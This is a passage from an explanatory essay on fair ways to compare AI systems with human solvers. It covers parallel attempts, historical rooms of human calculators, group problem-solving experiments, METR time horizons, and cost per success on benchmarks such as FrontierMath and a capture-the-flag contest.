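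Time can matter as well as the number of attempts. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for the world's best competitive programmers, an OpenAI system solved three of the five problems fairly quickly, but after two hours it had failed several times on the other two. It solved one of them after about three hours and the other later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It finished with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. It would also have won if the contest had ended after two hours, because no human had solved more than one problem by then.

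## A room full of human calculators

Suppose a computer solves a problem by running a thousand threads, which are sequences of steps that run in parallel. One could object that it is unfair to compare it with a lone mathematician with a calculator. If each thread counts as a worker, the fair comparison is with a room of a thousand people, each with a calculator. Riehl made a smaller version of this argument in Scientific American when she wrote that olympiad contestants would probably score higher too if they could pool their solutions.

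The advantage of a thousand people over one depends on the task. They can divide up work that comes in separate pieces, try the same problem independently, and check one another's results. But they can't do much to speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one. And when one person has an insight, they have to explain it, and the other 999 have to understand the explanation. Rooms like this existed before electronic computers, so there is some evidence of what they could do.

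### Dividing up the arithmetic

"Computer" used to be a job title, and one of the largest groups of human computers was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up during the Depression. According to NIST, the American standards institute, it had about 450 staff at its peak. Most only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by one-digit numbers, and only one or two divided. The workers didn't understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils, and a sign on the wall showed which colour to use for the answer. A planning committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke each calculation into worksheets that the workers could follow.

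These people could do an enormous amount of arithmetic, but they almost certainly couldn't have solved an olympiad problem. The committee supplied the method, and more people doing arithmetic wouldn't have produced a new one. So the thought experiment has to specify who the thousand people are, and they would need to be able to write proofs if the room is compared with a model that writes them.

Human computers also checked one another. A review in The Christian Science Monitor of a history of the profession describes a supervisor called the comparator, who looked for discrepancies. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and a person gets each one right 99% of the time. She will finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If two people do every step separately and repeat it when they disagree, an error gets through only when both make the same mistake. If that happens once in 100,000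 steps, the whole calculation is right 99.9% of the time, for a little over twice the labour. But the check is much weaker if both people learned the same wrong method.

The meteorologist Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, imagined a far larger room. He had worked out by hand how the pressure and wind would change at two points, and estimated that 32 practised people could do the same calculation as fast as the weather changed. He planned to divide the map into squares 200 km wide and calculate the weather in three-hour steps. He estimated that the whole globe would need 32 × 2,000 = 64,000 people.

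He pictured them in a huge round theatre with a map of the world painted on its walls. Each person would work on one equation, or part of one, for the region where she sat. Illuminated signs would show her latest numbers to her neighbours, who needed them for their own calculations. The man in charge would sit in a pulpit in the middle and shine a rosy light on regions that were running ahead and a blue light on those that had fallen behind.

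Richardson's figure was too low. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, counted 12,800 squares on the proposed map. Richardson worked with them in pairs, so 6,400 pairs with 32 people on each would require 204,800 people. That many people would only keep pace with the weather. Lynch assumed a useful forecast would have to run five times faster than the weather, which brought the total to over a million.

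The last multiplication is the least certain. Nobody can calculate the weather at noon until the figures for nine o'clock are finished, so the extra people can only split the work within each three-hour step more finely, with 160 people on each pair of squares instead of 32. Richardson expected people to work faster when they specialised in simpler parts, but that doesn't show that 160 people could share the work without many of them having to wait.

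### The race at Los Alamos

A real room of human calculators competed with machines in 1944 at Los Alamos, where the United States was designing the atomic bomb. The laboratory's human computers used Marchants, which were mechanical desk calculators. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, explains how Mary Frankel set up their work. A worksheet for finding the value halfway between two numbers in a table, for example, might have rows for the first number, the second number, their sum and half the sum.

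The laboratory had also ordered punched-card machines from IBM. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that he and his colleagues wanted to test their program before the machines came, so they ran it in a room of women with Marchants. Each woman did only one operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and passed her result to the next on a card. This was much faster than having every woman do all the steps, and it reached the speed that the planners had predicted for the IBM machines. But unlike the women, the machines didn't get tired and could work three shifts a day.

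Archer dates this trial to March 1944, before the machines arrived on 4 April. He then describes a separate race, arranged by Feynman to check the machines' results, in which the people kept up for a couple of days before they tired. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, reports only that they kept up on the first day. Either way, people with calculators matched a machine for a while, but the job suited them unusually well because the physicists had already broken it down into simple operations.

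Suppose 50 cards each need ten one-minute operations. One person would need 500 minutes. Ten people in such a production line would finish the first card after ten minutes and another every minute after that, so they would need 59 minutes. With 500 people in 50 lines, all the cards would be finished in ten minutes. Adding another 500 people wouldn't help, because no card can get through its ten operations in less than ten minutes.

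The same limit caused trouble once the IBM machines were running. Some machines had stood idle while a problem went round the room, so the operators sent two or three round at once on cards of different colours. According to Archer, this was a major reason output rose from less than one simulation a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. Feynman also credited the enthusiasm the operators showed once he was allowed to tell them what the numbers were for.

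Shortly before the first bomb test, a colleague asked Feynman for the answer to one new problem within about a month. Feynman said this was impossible, even though the group was finishing nearly two problems a month. The group worked on several problems at once, so each took much longer than the two weeks or so that this rate suggests. A room with a high rate of output may still take a long time to produce any particular answer.

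They did it anyway, by putting every other problem aside and working longer hours. The operators also found a way to correct mistakes without stopping. A wrong number on one card affected only nearby cards on the next pass, then spread a little further with each later pass. So while the full deck of 50 kept going round, they recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake. The small deck went round faster, and when it caught up they used it to replace the bad cards. This extra parallel work saved time on a single problem because errors spread slowly.

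### ENIAC and the flight of a shell

ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, was built to calculate the trajectories of artillery shells. The US Army needed these for firing tables, which told gunners what angle to use for a given distance. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) compares how long it takes to calculate the trajectory of a shell that stays in the air for 60 seconds. The last column of the table divides the person's time by the machine's, which gives the number of people needed to match the machine's output.

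| Method | Time for one trajectory | People needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled person with a desk calculator | About 20 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyzer, a mechanical computer | 15 minutes | 80 |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 2,400 |

Sources differ on how long the calculation took a person. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours instead of 20, which would reduce the room from 2,400 people to 1,440. The two figures may refer to different trajectories or methods.

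If 2,400 people each worked on a different trajectory, the room would finish 2,400 trajectories in 20 hours of work, as many as ENIAC. But its first results would come only at the end of those 20 hours, whereas ENIAC would finish its first trajectory in half a minute, less time than the shell would take to land.

Putting all 2,400 people on one trajectory wouldn't help much. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) explains that the Army built ENIAC mainly to calculate trajectories step by step. Each step uses the shell's position and speed at one moment to calculate them a moment later, and the next step starts from those results. One person could work out the height while another worked out the distance and a third checked both, but nobody could start on the shell's tenth second until somebody had finished the ninth.

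In general, if a fraction s of the work has to be done in order and the rest divides perfectly among n people, the time falls from 1 to

s + (1 − s)/n

By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work has to be done in order, a thousand people finish about 9.9 times as fast as one person, and no number of people could finish more than ten times as fast. The formula overestimates the room's speed because it leaves out the time people spend talking to each other.

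People could still beat ENIAC when the problem was new. Weik says that setting it up for one took weeks. Suppose it took two weeks, and that each case of the new problem took as long as a trajectory. A hundred people on 40-hour weeks would have finished 400 cases by the time ENIAC was ready to start. ENIAC would then have caught up in less than three and a half hours.

### What the room matches

Matching one person to each thread is only one way to choose the size of the room. If we counted machines, we would compare ENIAC with one person, but if we counted output, we would compare it with 2,400. If a thousand people and a thousand copies of a model each work for an hour, both sides put in 1,000 hours of labour time, but each copy may do far more or far less in that hour than a person.

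The argument is right about how to interpret a score from many attempts. Extra attempts would raise people's scores too, so a comparison of ability should give both sides either one attempt or many.

However, people sometimes wrongly use the room to dismiss what a machine has done. A company can run a thousand copies of a model, but it could hardly hire a thousand number theorists. To learn what the machine would add to its work, the company should compare it with the people it could hire, who may be one person or a small team. The room is a good standard for comparing machines and people under matched conditions, but usually a poor one for comparing them with their usual equipment.

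### When four people try the same puzzle

Psychologists faced the same problem of comparing unequal numbers of solvers decades before language models. In an experiment by Marjorie Shaw in the early 1930s, 21 students worked alone on three puzzles, while others worked in five groups of four. In the first puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives had to cross a river in a small boat. The second was the similar missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and the third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs without putting a larger one on a smaller one.

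The groups did much better, and social scientists often cited this as evidence that working together helps people solve problems. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked whether the groups did better just because they had more people. Under their Model A, a group succeeds if at least one of its members could have solved the puzzle alone. The model's predictions therefore come from the pass@k formula, with people in place of attempts.

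| Puzzle | Solved by individuals | Solved by groups | Model A's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

In the husbands and discs puzzles, having more people explains most of the groups' advantage, and the rest could easily be chance. No individual solved the missionaries puzzle, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three did. Lorge and Solomon rejected Model A for this puzzle. With only five groups, though, the experiment is weak evidence either way. Two of the groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so one or two able students could account for much of the difference.

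Lorge and Solomon's Model B allows for members who each solve part of a puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has two stages. A group succeeds if it has someone who can do both stages, or one person for each. For the jealous husbands puzzle, Lorge and Solomon supposed that 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61% of the time, close to the observed 60%. But they had picked the percentages to fit the result, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is possible. To test it properly, they suggested giving people who fail the first stage its solution and seeing whether they can do the second.

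Shaw's records of mistakes give some support to the idea of stages. On the jealous husbands problem, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the five groups did. If 8 people in 21 can find the first move, about 85% of groups of four will include at least one of them, and there is about a 45% chance that all five groups will. So it isn't surprising that no group got the move wrong, provided that the other members accepted the right move when someone suggested it.

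Model B matters much more in a large room. Suppose nobody can solve a problem alone, but 5% of people can do the first half and a different 5% can do the second. A thousand separate attempts will all fail, but a group of 100 people has about a 99% chance of including at least one person for each half. If those people can find each other and recognise that the first half is right, they can solve the problem together. Communication can therefore produce solutions that pass@k doesn't capture, which may be why Wang and colleagues' teams of AI agents did so much better than separate agents on the formal proof.

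Hoppe later used Lorge and Solomon's approach as a baseline in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. The formula is useful for this even if it is often wrong, because comparing a group's performance with Model A's prediction shows whether the group gained or lost by working together.

### What people lose by talking

Talking can easily make a group less productive. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas with a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later, as Diehl and Stroebe (1987) recount in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*. People brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then combined the ideas of sets of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicate ideas only once. Psychologists call such a set a *nominal group*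 because it is a group in name only. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had talked.

Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two. The total quality of nominal groups' ideas was also higher, but mostly because they had more ideas, and other measures of quality gave inconsistent results.

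Diehl and Stroebe tested whether group members were leaving the work to each other. In an experiment with 48 schoolboys, they told some that they would assess each boy's ideas separately and others that they would assess the ideas of four boys together. The boys produced more ideas when they expected individual assessment, but those in groups still did considerably worse than those working alone. In a later experiment, Diehl and Stroebe found that most of the groups' shortfall came from *production blocking*. Only one person can speak at a time, and while the others wait they may forget their ideas, decide against them, or lose their train of thought by listening.

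Blocking should get worse with more people, and an earlier experiment with groups of five, seven and nine found that nominal groups' lead grew with group size. In a room of a thousand, giving everyone one minute to speak would take nearly 17 hours. People would do better to work alone first and write down their ideas.

Copies of a language model don't need to take turns, because they can all post notes at once, but they still have to read the notes. A thousand notes of 200 words each come to 200,000 words, which is a lot for any solver to read before starting work, although a model reads much faster than a person. The copies can share an insight far more quickly than people can, but they too have to find it among the other notes.

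Brainstorming is also an unusually bad task for a group that talks, because the researchers count every idea and nobody has to choose between them. Discussion may help people choose. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people looked for hidden rules, and when they had more time, the groups did as well as the best individuals, which is about as good as Model A allows. The experimenters knew the rule, so they could pick out the best individual afterwards, but the group had to recognise the right answer for itself.

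### Eight teams against one model

In 2025 Epoch AI organised a competition that had both teamwork and separate attempts. Epoch AI wanted a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics questions. About 40 people took part at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some were undergraduates with excellent competition records, and others were specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

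The organisers chose the problems to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Seven were general, and the other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. General problems were worth one point and advanced problems two, and teams earned an extra point for each area in which they solved a problem. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

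The machine was OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort, then the best model on the benchmark. It had one attempt at each problem.

| Solver | Share solved | Approximate number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | 5 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The model did better than the average team but worse than the teams' *union score*, which counts a problem if any team solved it. Whether the model or the people won on these 23 problems therefore depends on which human score is used. The claim that the model won is weak anyway, since it beat the average team by about half a problem. Teams generally solved between three and six problems (13% to 26%), and the model solved five.

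The union score compares eight human attempts with one machine attempt. Epoch AI recognised this and compared the union to a "pass@8" for people. The matching figure would be o4-mini's own pass@8, but we can't work that out from the published result. If o4-mini always solved the same five problems, its pass@8 would also be 22%, and people would still score higher. But with seven more attempts at each of the 18 problems it missed, even a 2.6% chance of success per attempt would have given it three more problems on average, enough to match the teams.

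One good argument for comparing the union with a single attempt is that none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced areas, so a team could miss a problem because nobody on it knew the subject. The model's training covered all four. Combining the teams fills in the missing knowledge, as a single team with the right specialists would have done. For this reason, Epoch AI put the human score on these problems between the two figures, at about 20% to 30%.

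Missing specialists probably don't explain the whole gap. Eight of the problems needed only an undergraduate's background or less. The model and the average team both solved about half of those, but 75% were solved by at least one team. Specialist knowledge should matter much less on these problems, so the extra attempts themselves seem to have helped, though the difference is only two problems.

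Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the union's to 52%. But the same adjustment would have given o4-mini about 37%, although it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy, in which case the adjusted human scores are too high as well.

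### Why eight teams didn't solve 81%

If each of the eight teams had a 19% chance of solving every problem, and the teams were independent, the chance that at least one of them solved a given problem would be 1 − 0.81^8, or 81%. Together they would have solved about 19 of the 23 problems, but they actually solved eight.

Uneven difficulty is a simpler explanation for the overlap in the teams' correct answers than the teams all thinking alike. An average of 19% means that the eight teams gave about 35 correct answers in total. Those answers covered only eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of them, while no team solved any of the other 15. If every team had a 55% chance on each of the eight problems and no chance on the rest, the average team would score 19%, and together the teams would almost always solve 35%, even if they worked independently.

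Adding another hundred teams of the same kind might have changed very little, depending on whether the 15 unsolved problems were impossible for such people or only very hard. Eight teams are too few to tell. More time might have helped more than more teams. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, but a team that tried all 23 in turn would have had less than 12 minutes for each.

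### Different people and identical copies

The benefit of a group's size also depends on how much its members differ. A thousand people who each solve a different 1% of a test may together solve all of it, but a thousand copies of a program that always solves the same 1% will still solve only 1%.

Real people and real models both fall between these extremes. People have studied different subjects and worked with different colleagues, so a topologist may see an approach that a number theorist would miss. But people can also share gaps in their knowledge. Epoch AI's participants came mostly from around Boston, where, according to Epoch AI, few mathematicians specialise in analysis, and recruiting another eight teams there might not have filled that gap.

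Copies of a model have the same training, so they know the same theorems. Their answers differ only because the model picks its words partly at random or because the developer gives them different instructions. These differences can lead the copies to try different approaches, which sometimes helps a great deal, as Codex's large gains from a hundred attempts show. But running more copies can't supply a fact the model never learned, unless one of them can look it up or work it out.

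The competition offers a hint about how much different models vary in the problems they can solve. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini, so combining their answers would not have solved any more. If all 23 problems had been equally hard, two independent solvers with five correct answers each would have solved the same five only about once in 34,000 times. But the problems weren't equally hard, and these five may have been the easiest for any solver. At least one human team had also solved each of them.

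To compare the variety directly, an experimenter could run o4-mini eight times on the 23 problems and see how its union score grows with each run. The teams' score grew from an average of 19% for one team to 35% for eight. If the model's score stayed near 22%, the extra runs would be adding much less than the extra teams did. If it rose past 35%, the eight runs together would have solved more of the problems than the 40 people on the teams did.

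Variety also helps with checking, because two human computers who learned arithmetic in different schools are unlikely to make the same slip on the same line. Copies of a model may share a flaw, and then even a careful check of one copy's work by another will miss the resulting error. A thousand copies can therefore be much less useful for checking than a thousand people, even if every copy is more accurate than any of the people.

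## Comparing at equal time and equal cost

Suppose a hundred copies of a model solve a problem in one hour, and a mathematician solves it in 20 hours. The copies take a twentieth of the mathematician's *elapsed time*, measured from start to finish, but five times the *labour time*, the total hours worked by all people or copies. An engineer whose factory has stopped will care about elapsed time. Labour time is a better guide to how efficiently each side works, since a developer can't improve it just by running more copies.

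Labour time doesn't determine cost, though, because the price of an hour's work varies. Wang and colleagues compared teams of their small model with agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, they could run eight teams of ten small agents. On the formal proof, those 80 small agents scored 52.0, while the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. The small model won four of the eight equal-cost comparisons.

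### Two, eight and 32 hours of research engineering

RE-Bench compares people and models given equal labour time on seven tasks from machine-learning research. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without supervision, published it in 2024. One task is to make a piece of code for a graphics processor run faster, and another is to predict from small experiments how best to train a larger model. The supplied starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

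For the larger time budgets, METR took the best result from several runs, for both human experts and AI agents. A person's 32 hours consisted of four eight-hour attempts, while a model's could be split into many shorter runs, such as 64 half-hour runs. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent.

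Experts need time to understand a task, so a two-hour limit hurts them most. The models of 2024 worked quickly but gained less from additional hours, much as o1 did in PaperBench. These hours measure total labour rather than elapsed time. If all the runs happen in parallel, four experts take eight hours to complete 32 hours of labour, while 64 half-hour machine runs take 30 minutes. The experts would produce the better solution, but the machine would deliver its solution 16 times sooner.

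The introduction to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with a METR researcher, places the leading models of the time between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts over eight hours. Taking the best of several runs raised their ranking significantly, but not to the level of the top experts.

Later models have done far better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates on the seven tasks, taken from METR's published records. Of the 2024 models, o1-preview passed about 1% of the time and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9%. GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%, though GPT-5.2 passed only 35%. A pass rate doesn't show how far a solution exceeded the pass mark, and these records don't repeat the comparison with experts at two, eight and 32 hours. But there is no longer much reason to assume that people outperform models after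 eight hours.

### Human working time as a scale

METR also uses human working time to measure how hard a task is. It times people with relevant expertise on a task, then runs a model on the same task. After repeating this for many tasks of different lengths, it fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

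The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time people take, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take people about 36 seconds. This helps to explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is harder to get reliable human times.

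A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a task in three minutes or use many hours of computing. The horizon measures neither the machine's elapsed time nor its labour time, so a model with a longer horizon isn't necessarily faster or cheaper.

Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks, where they matter most. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates are too high, the strongest models will seem to have longer horizons than they do.

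In January 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but the plausible range ran from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the collection, along with the software that ran the tests, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, though neither model had changed. The estimated time for the horizon to double, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance. It also said that few tasks in the new collection were still beyond the latest models, which makes those models' horizons hard to measure.

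These tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, as METR puts it. A program can score them, and they seldom require dealing with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a five-hour horizon does not show that a model can do half of what an employee does in an afternoon.

A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, objects to the fixed 50% threshold because the people METR timed also failed some tasks. If people completed only 30% of the 16-hour tasks and a model completed 40%, the model would outperform them, but its horizon would still be shorter than 16 hours. The post therefore measures the horizon by the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people were. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

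Asking for a human success rate is reasonable, but METR has played down its own because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Someone who gives up after six hours because the pay isn't worth it lowers the human rate, even if she could have finished the task. The faster trend may therefore partly reflect how long people were willing to keep working.

### Cost per success

An employer usually wants to know what a correct answer costs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of attempts needed. The solver always makes the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and she is back where she started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If an attempt costs c, then

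cost per success = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models and treats paying a human expert as another way to get the answer. If a model never solves a problem, its cost per success is infinite, however cheap each attempt is.

In this invented example, a machine attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, while a person charges $60 and succeeds 80% of the time. The last column includes a $10 cost for checking each answer, right or wrong.

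| Solver | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | With a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $2 | 5% | $40 | $240 |
| Person | $60 | 80% | $75 | $87.50 |

The machine needs 20 checks on average and the person needs 1.25, so the machine is cheaper if checking is free but much more expensive if each check costs $10. The two cost the same when a check costs about $1.87. A proof assistant or automatic tests would keep the cost of a check well below that, but a lawyer reading a contract would not. At $10 a check, the machine would have to succeed about 14% of the time to match the person's cost.

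The $40 is also an average. A buyer who spends exactly $40 gets 20 attempts and has a 64% chance of at least one success. About one buyer in 20 would still have no success after 60 attempts, which cost $120.

Erol and colleagues estimated the human cost from the qualifications a problem requires, the usual pay and the time the problem takes. For school contest problems, they could infer the time from the contest rules. They assumed that qualified experts are almost always right, which favors people in the comparison. Experts scored 65% on GPQA, and at that accuracy a correct answer would cost about 50% more.

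They then compared models released up to early 2025, counting either the model's cost or the expert's for each problem, whichever was lower. On the 2024 AIME, the average cost was $2.03 with o3-mini and $15.33 with the small Llama-3.1-8B. The small model was the better choice for adding two-digit numbers. Those prices are out of date, but solving a hard problem can still cost more with a cheap model than with a more expensive one.

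They also found that majority voting rarely justified its cost. If voting over five attempts raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the cost per success rises from 1.67 to 7.14 times the price of one attempt. The formula doesn't include the cost of mistakes, so a buyer might still choose voting when mistakes are very expensive.

### What belongs in the bill

It is easy to leave out the preparation on both sides. A developer may spend years and a great deal of money training a model, and a mathematician may spend 20 years in education. Charging all of that preparation to a single problem would make the answer look absurdly expensive, but the share per problem may be small when spread over everything the model or the mathematician will ever do. For example, training that costs $100 million comes to $1 million per problem if the model solves a hundred problems, and one cent if it solves ten billion.

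For someone who only wants to buy answers, the simplest rule is to compare the price of the machine's answers with the price of the person's. Wages already reflect some of the cost of education, and developers may set their prices to recover some of the cost of training. But a company may sell below cost to attract customers, and an employer pays for offices and pensions as well as wages. It would be unfair to include the cost of training the machine but not the cost of educating the person, or the reverse.

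Even when both solvers are machines, their costs may be measured differently. Wang and colleagues priced their small model by the cost of renting the processors and GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's charge per token, which may include profit and some of the cost of training. This is a sensible way to compare what a buyer would pay, but it may exaggerate the small model's efficiency.

The cost of an answer should always include failed runs. If a developer makes 50 attempts at $100 each and announces the one that worked, the answer cost $5,000. The cost of checking should also be included whenever the buyer wouldn't otherwise know which answer is right.

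### Second place for $96

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams look for weaknesses in programs or recover hidden data, and prove their success by submitting a secret text called a flag. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 24-hour competition at a university for 95 participants, with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. They also ran four AI agents on the same challenges, each with three different Claude models.

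The best combination scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the top ten human teams. The paper gives the cost as $96.32 in its introduction and $95.32 in its results section. The agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with limits of $3, $5 and $10. Nobody had to check its answers, because a flag is either right or wrong.

The paper also gives average spending by type of challenge, from which one can work out the cost per success, including failures:

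| Agent and model | Solved, of 17 | Points | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4,900 | $95 | $8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | $57 | $5 |
| Proprietary agent, Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | $420 | $42 |
| Proprietary agent, Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 1,100 | $128 | $43 |

Haiku was the cheapest model per token but the most expensive of these per solved challenge. Claude Code came second among the agents and was the best value. A breakdown by difficulty in the same paper gives somewhat different totals but the same order for the four.

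The $96 covers only the use of the model, not the work of building the agent or the 64-core server it ran on. It also leaves out the cost of the other 11 combinations, and nobody knew in advance which would do best. That cost matters to a team that has to find the best agent, but not to a buyer who already knows which one to choose.

Tang and colleagues didn't price the human work. If three students each worked 16 hours at $15 an hour, their team would have cost $720. The agent would be much cheaper than that, and probably still cheaper at any reasonable wage. However, 41 of the participants had an assistant that ran the same Claude models, so this doesn't quite compare the agent with unaided people.

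The agent reached its score after about four hours of running time, which Tang and colleagues describe as roughly a fifth of what people needed. The paper's average times for all 17 challenges add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four hours probably exclude much of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved. A team of three working throughout a 24-hour contest would have put in 72 hours of labour. Fifteen hours is also about a fifth of 72, but the agent's four hours of running time and the contest's 24-hour length measure different things.

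### Two budgets for Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 of them, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a proof assistant that can check a finished proof at almost no cost.

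In the standard test, a model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports both counts but says that only the first is a benchmark score, since the later attempts didn't follow fixed rules.

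| Condition | Solved, of 68 | Approximate spending | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, $300 limit | 2 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

The three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, though individual proofs weren't necessarily expensive. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for an average of $159, and problem 126 in all four, for an average of $211. Most of the money went on problems it never solved, including 172 completed attempts at 56 of them. The cost per success on these unsolved problems may be infinite or just very high. So $10,000 is the price of a solution to some problem on the list, and paying it wouldn't guarantee a proof of a particular conjecture.

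The number of solutions also depended on the price of tokens. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test began, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, Astra disproved problem 1 for a little over $200. At Astra's actual prices the attempt cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. If Astra had cost the same as Sol, the same proofs would have counted as three solutions within the limit instead of two. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see its remaining budget as calculated at Sol's prices and may have paced itself accordingly.

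The benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The page doesn't give the cost of the solutions, so the count doesn't show how many problems Astra or any other model could solve for $300 each.

We have no human cost per success to compare with the $10,000, because nobody recorded the hours that mathematicians spent without success on Problem 1, which dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom call $10,000 modest for an important open problem, which seems fair because it would pay for only a month or two of a researcher's time. But the figure doesn't include the work of understanding the proofs, which mathematicians have only begun.

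### Energy or operations instead of money

The trouble with Astra's prices is a good argument for a physical unit, because the attempt on problem 1 used the same amount of electricity and number of arithmetic operations whatever OpenAI charged for it. A physical unit would also let researchers compare results from different years without correcting for falling prices, and a proof wouldn't count as cheaper just because its author lived in a country with lower wages.

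Comparing by energy use works much less well for people than for machines. A brain uses roughly 20 watts and a whole body at rest about 100, so an eight-hour day of thinking takes 0.16 kilowatt-hours if we count only the brain and 0.8 if we count the body. Canaan and colleagues had the same difficulty with chess. We would also have to decide whether to include heating the mathematician's office and cooling the data centre.

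Energy also doesn't measure how scarce a skill is. A leading number theorist and a first-year student use about the same amount of energy in an hour, but an employer can't replace the theorist with the student. Operations are an even worse common unit because nobody can count them in a brain.

Erol and colleagues argue for measuring in money because it combines performance and cost in a figure that people can easily interpret, whereas a fixed computing budget or a word count ties the result to one constraint. They are right when the choice is between hiring a person and running a machine. Counting operations is better for comparing two runs of the same model, and measuring energy is better for estimating what a data centre will draw from the grid. A price is more useful when the tokens and hours behind it are public. Adamczewski and Bloom could correct Astra's score only because they had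 kept the token counts.

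## People who may use AI

Programmers, analysts and doctors may now use an AI model in their usual work, perhaps the same model that an experimenter wants to compare them with. A test that allows people their usual equipment would let them use the model, but some of their score would then be due to the model.

### Can a tool be part of a mind?

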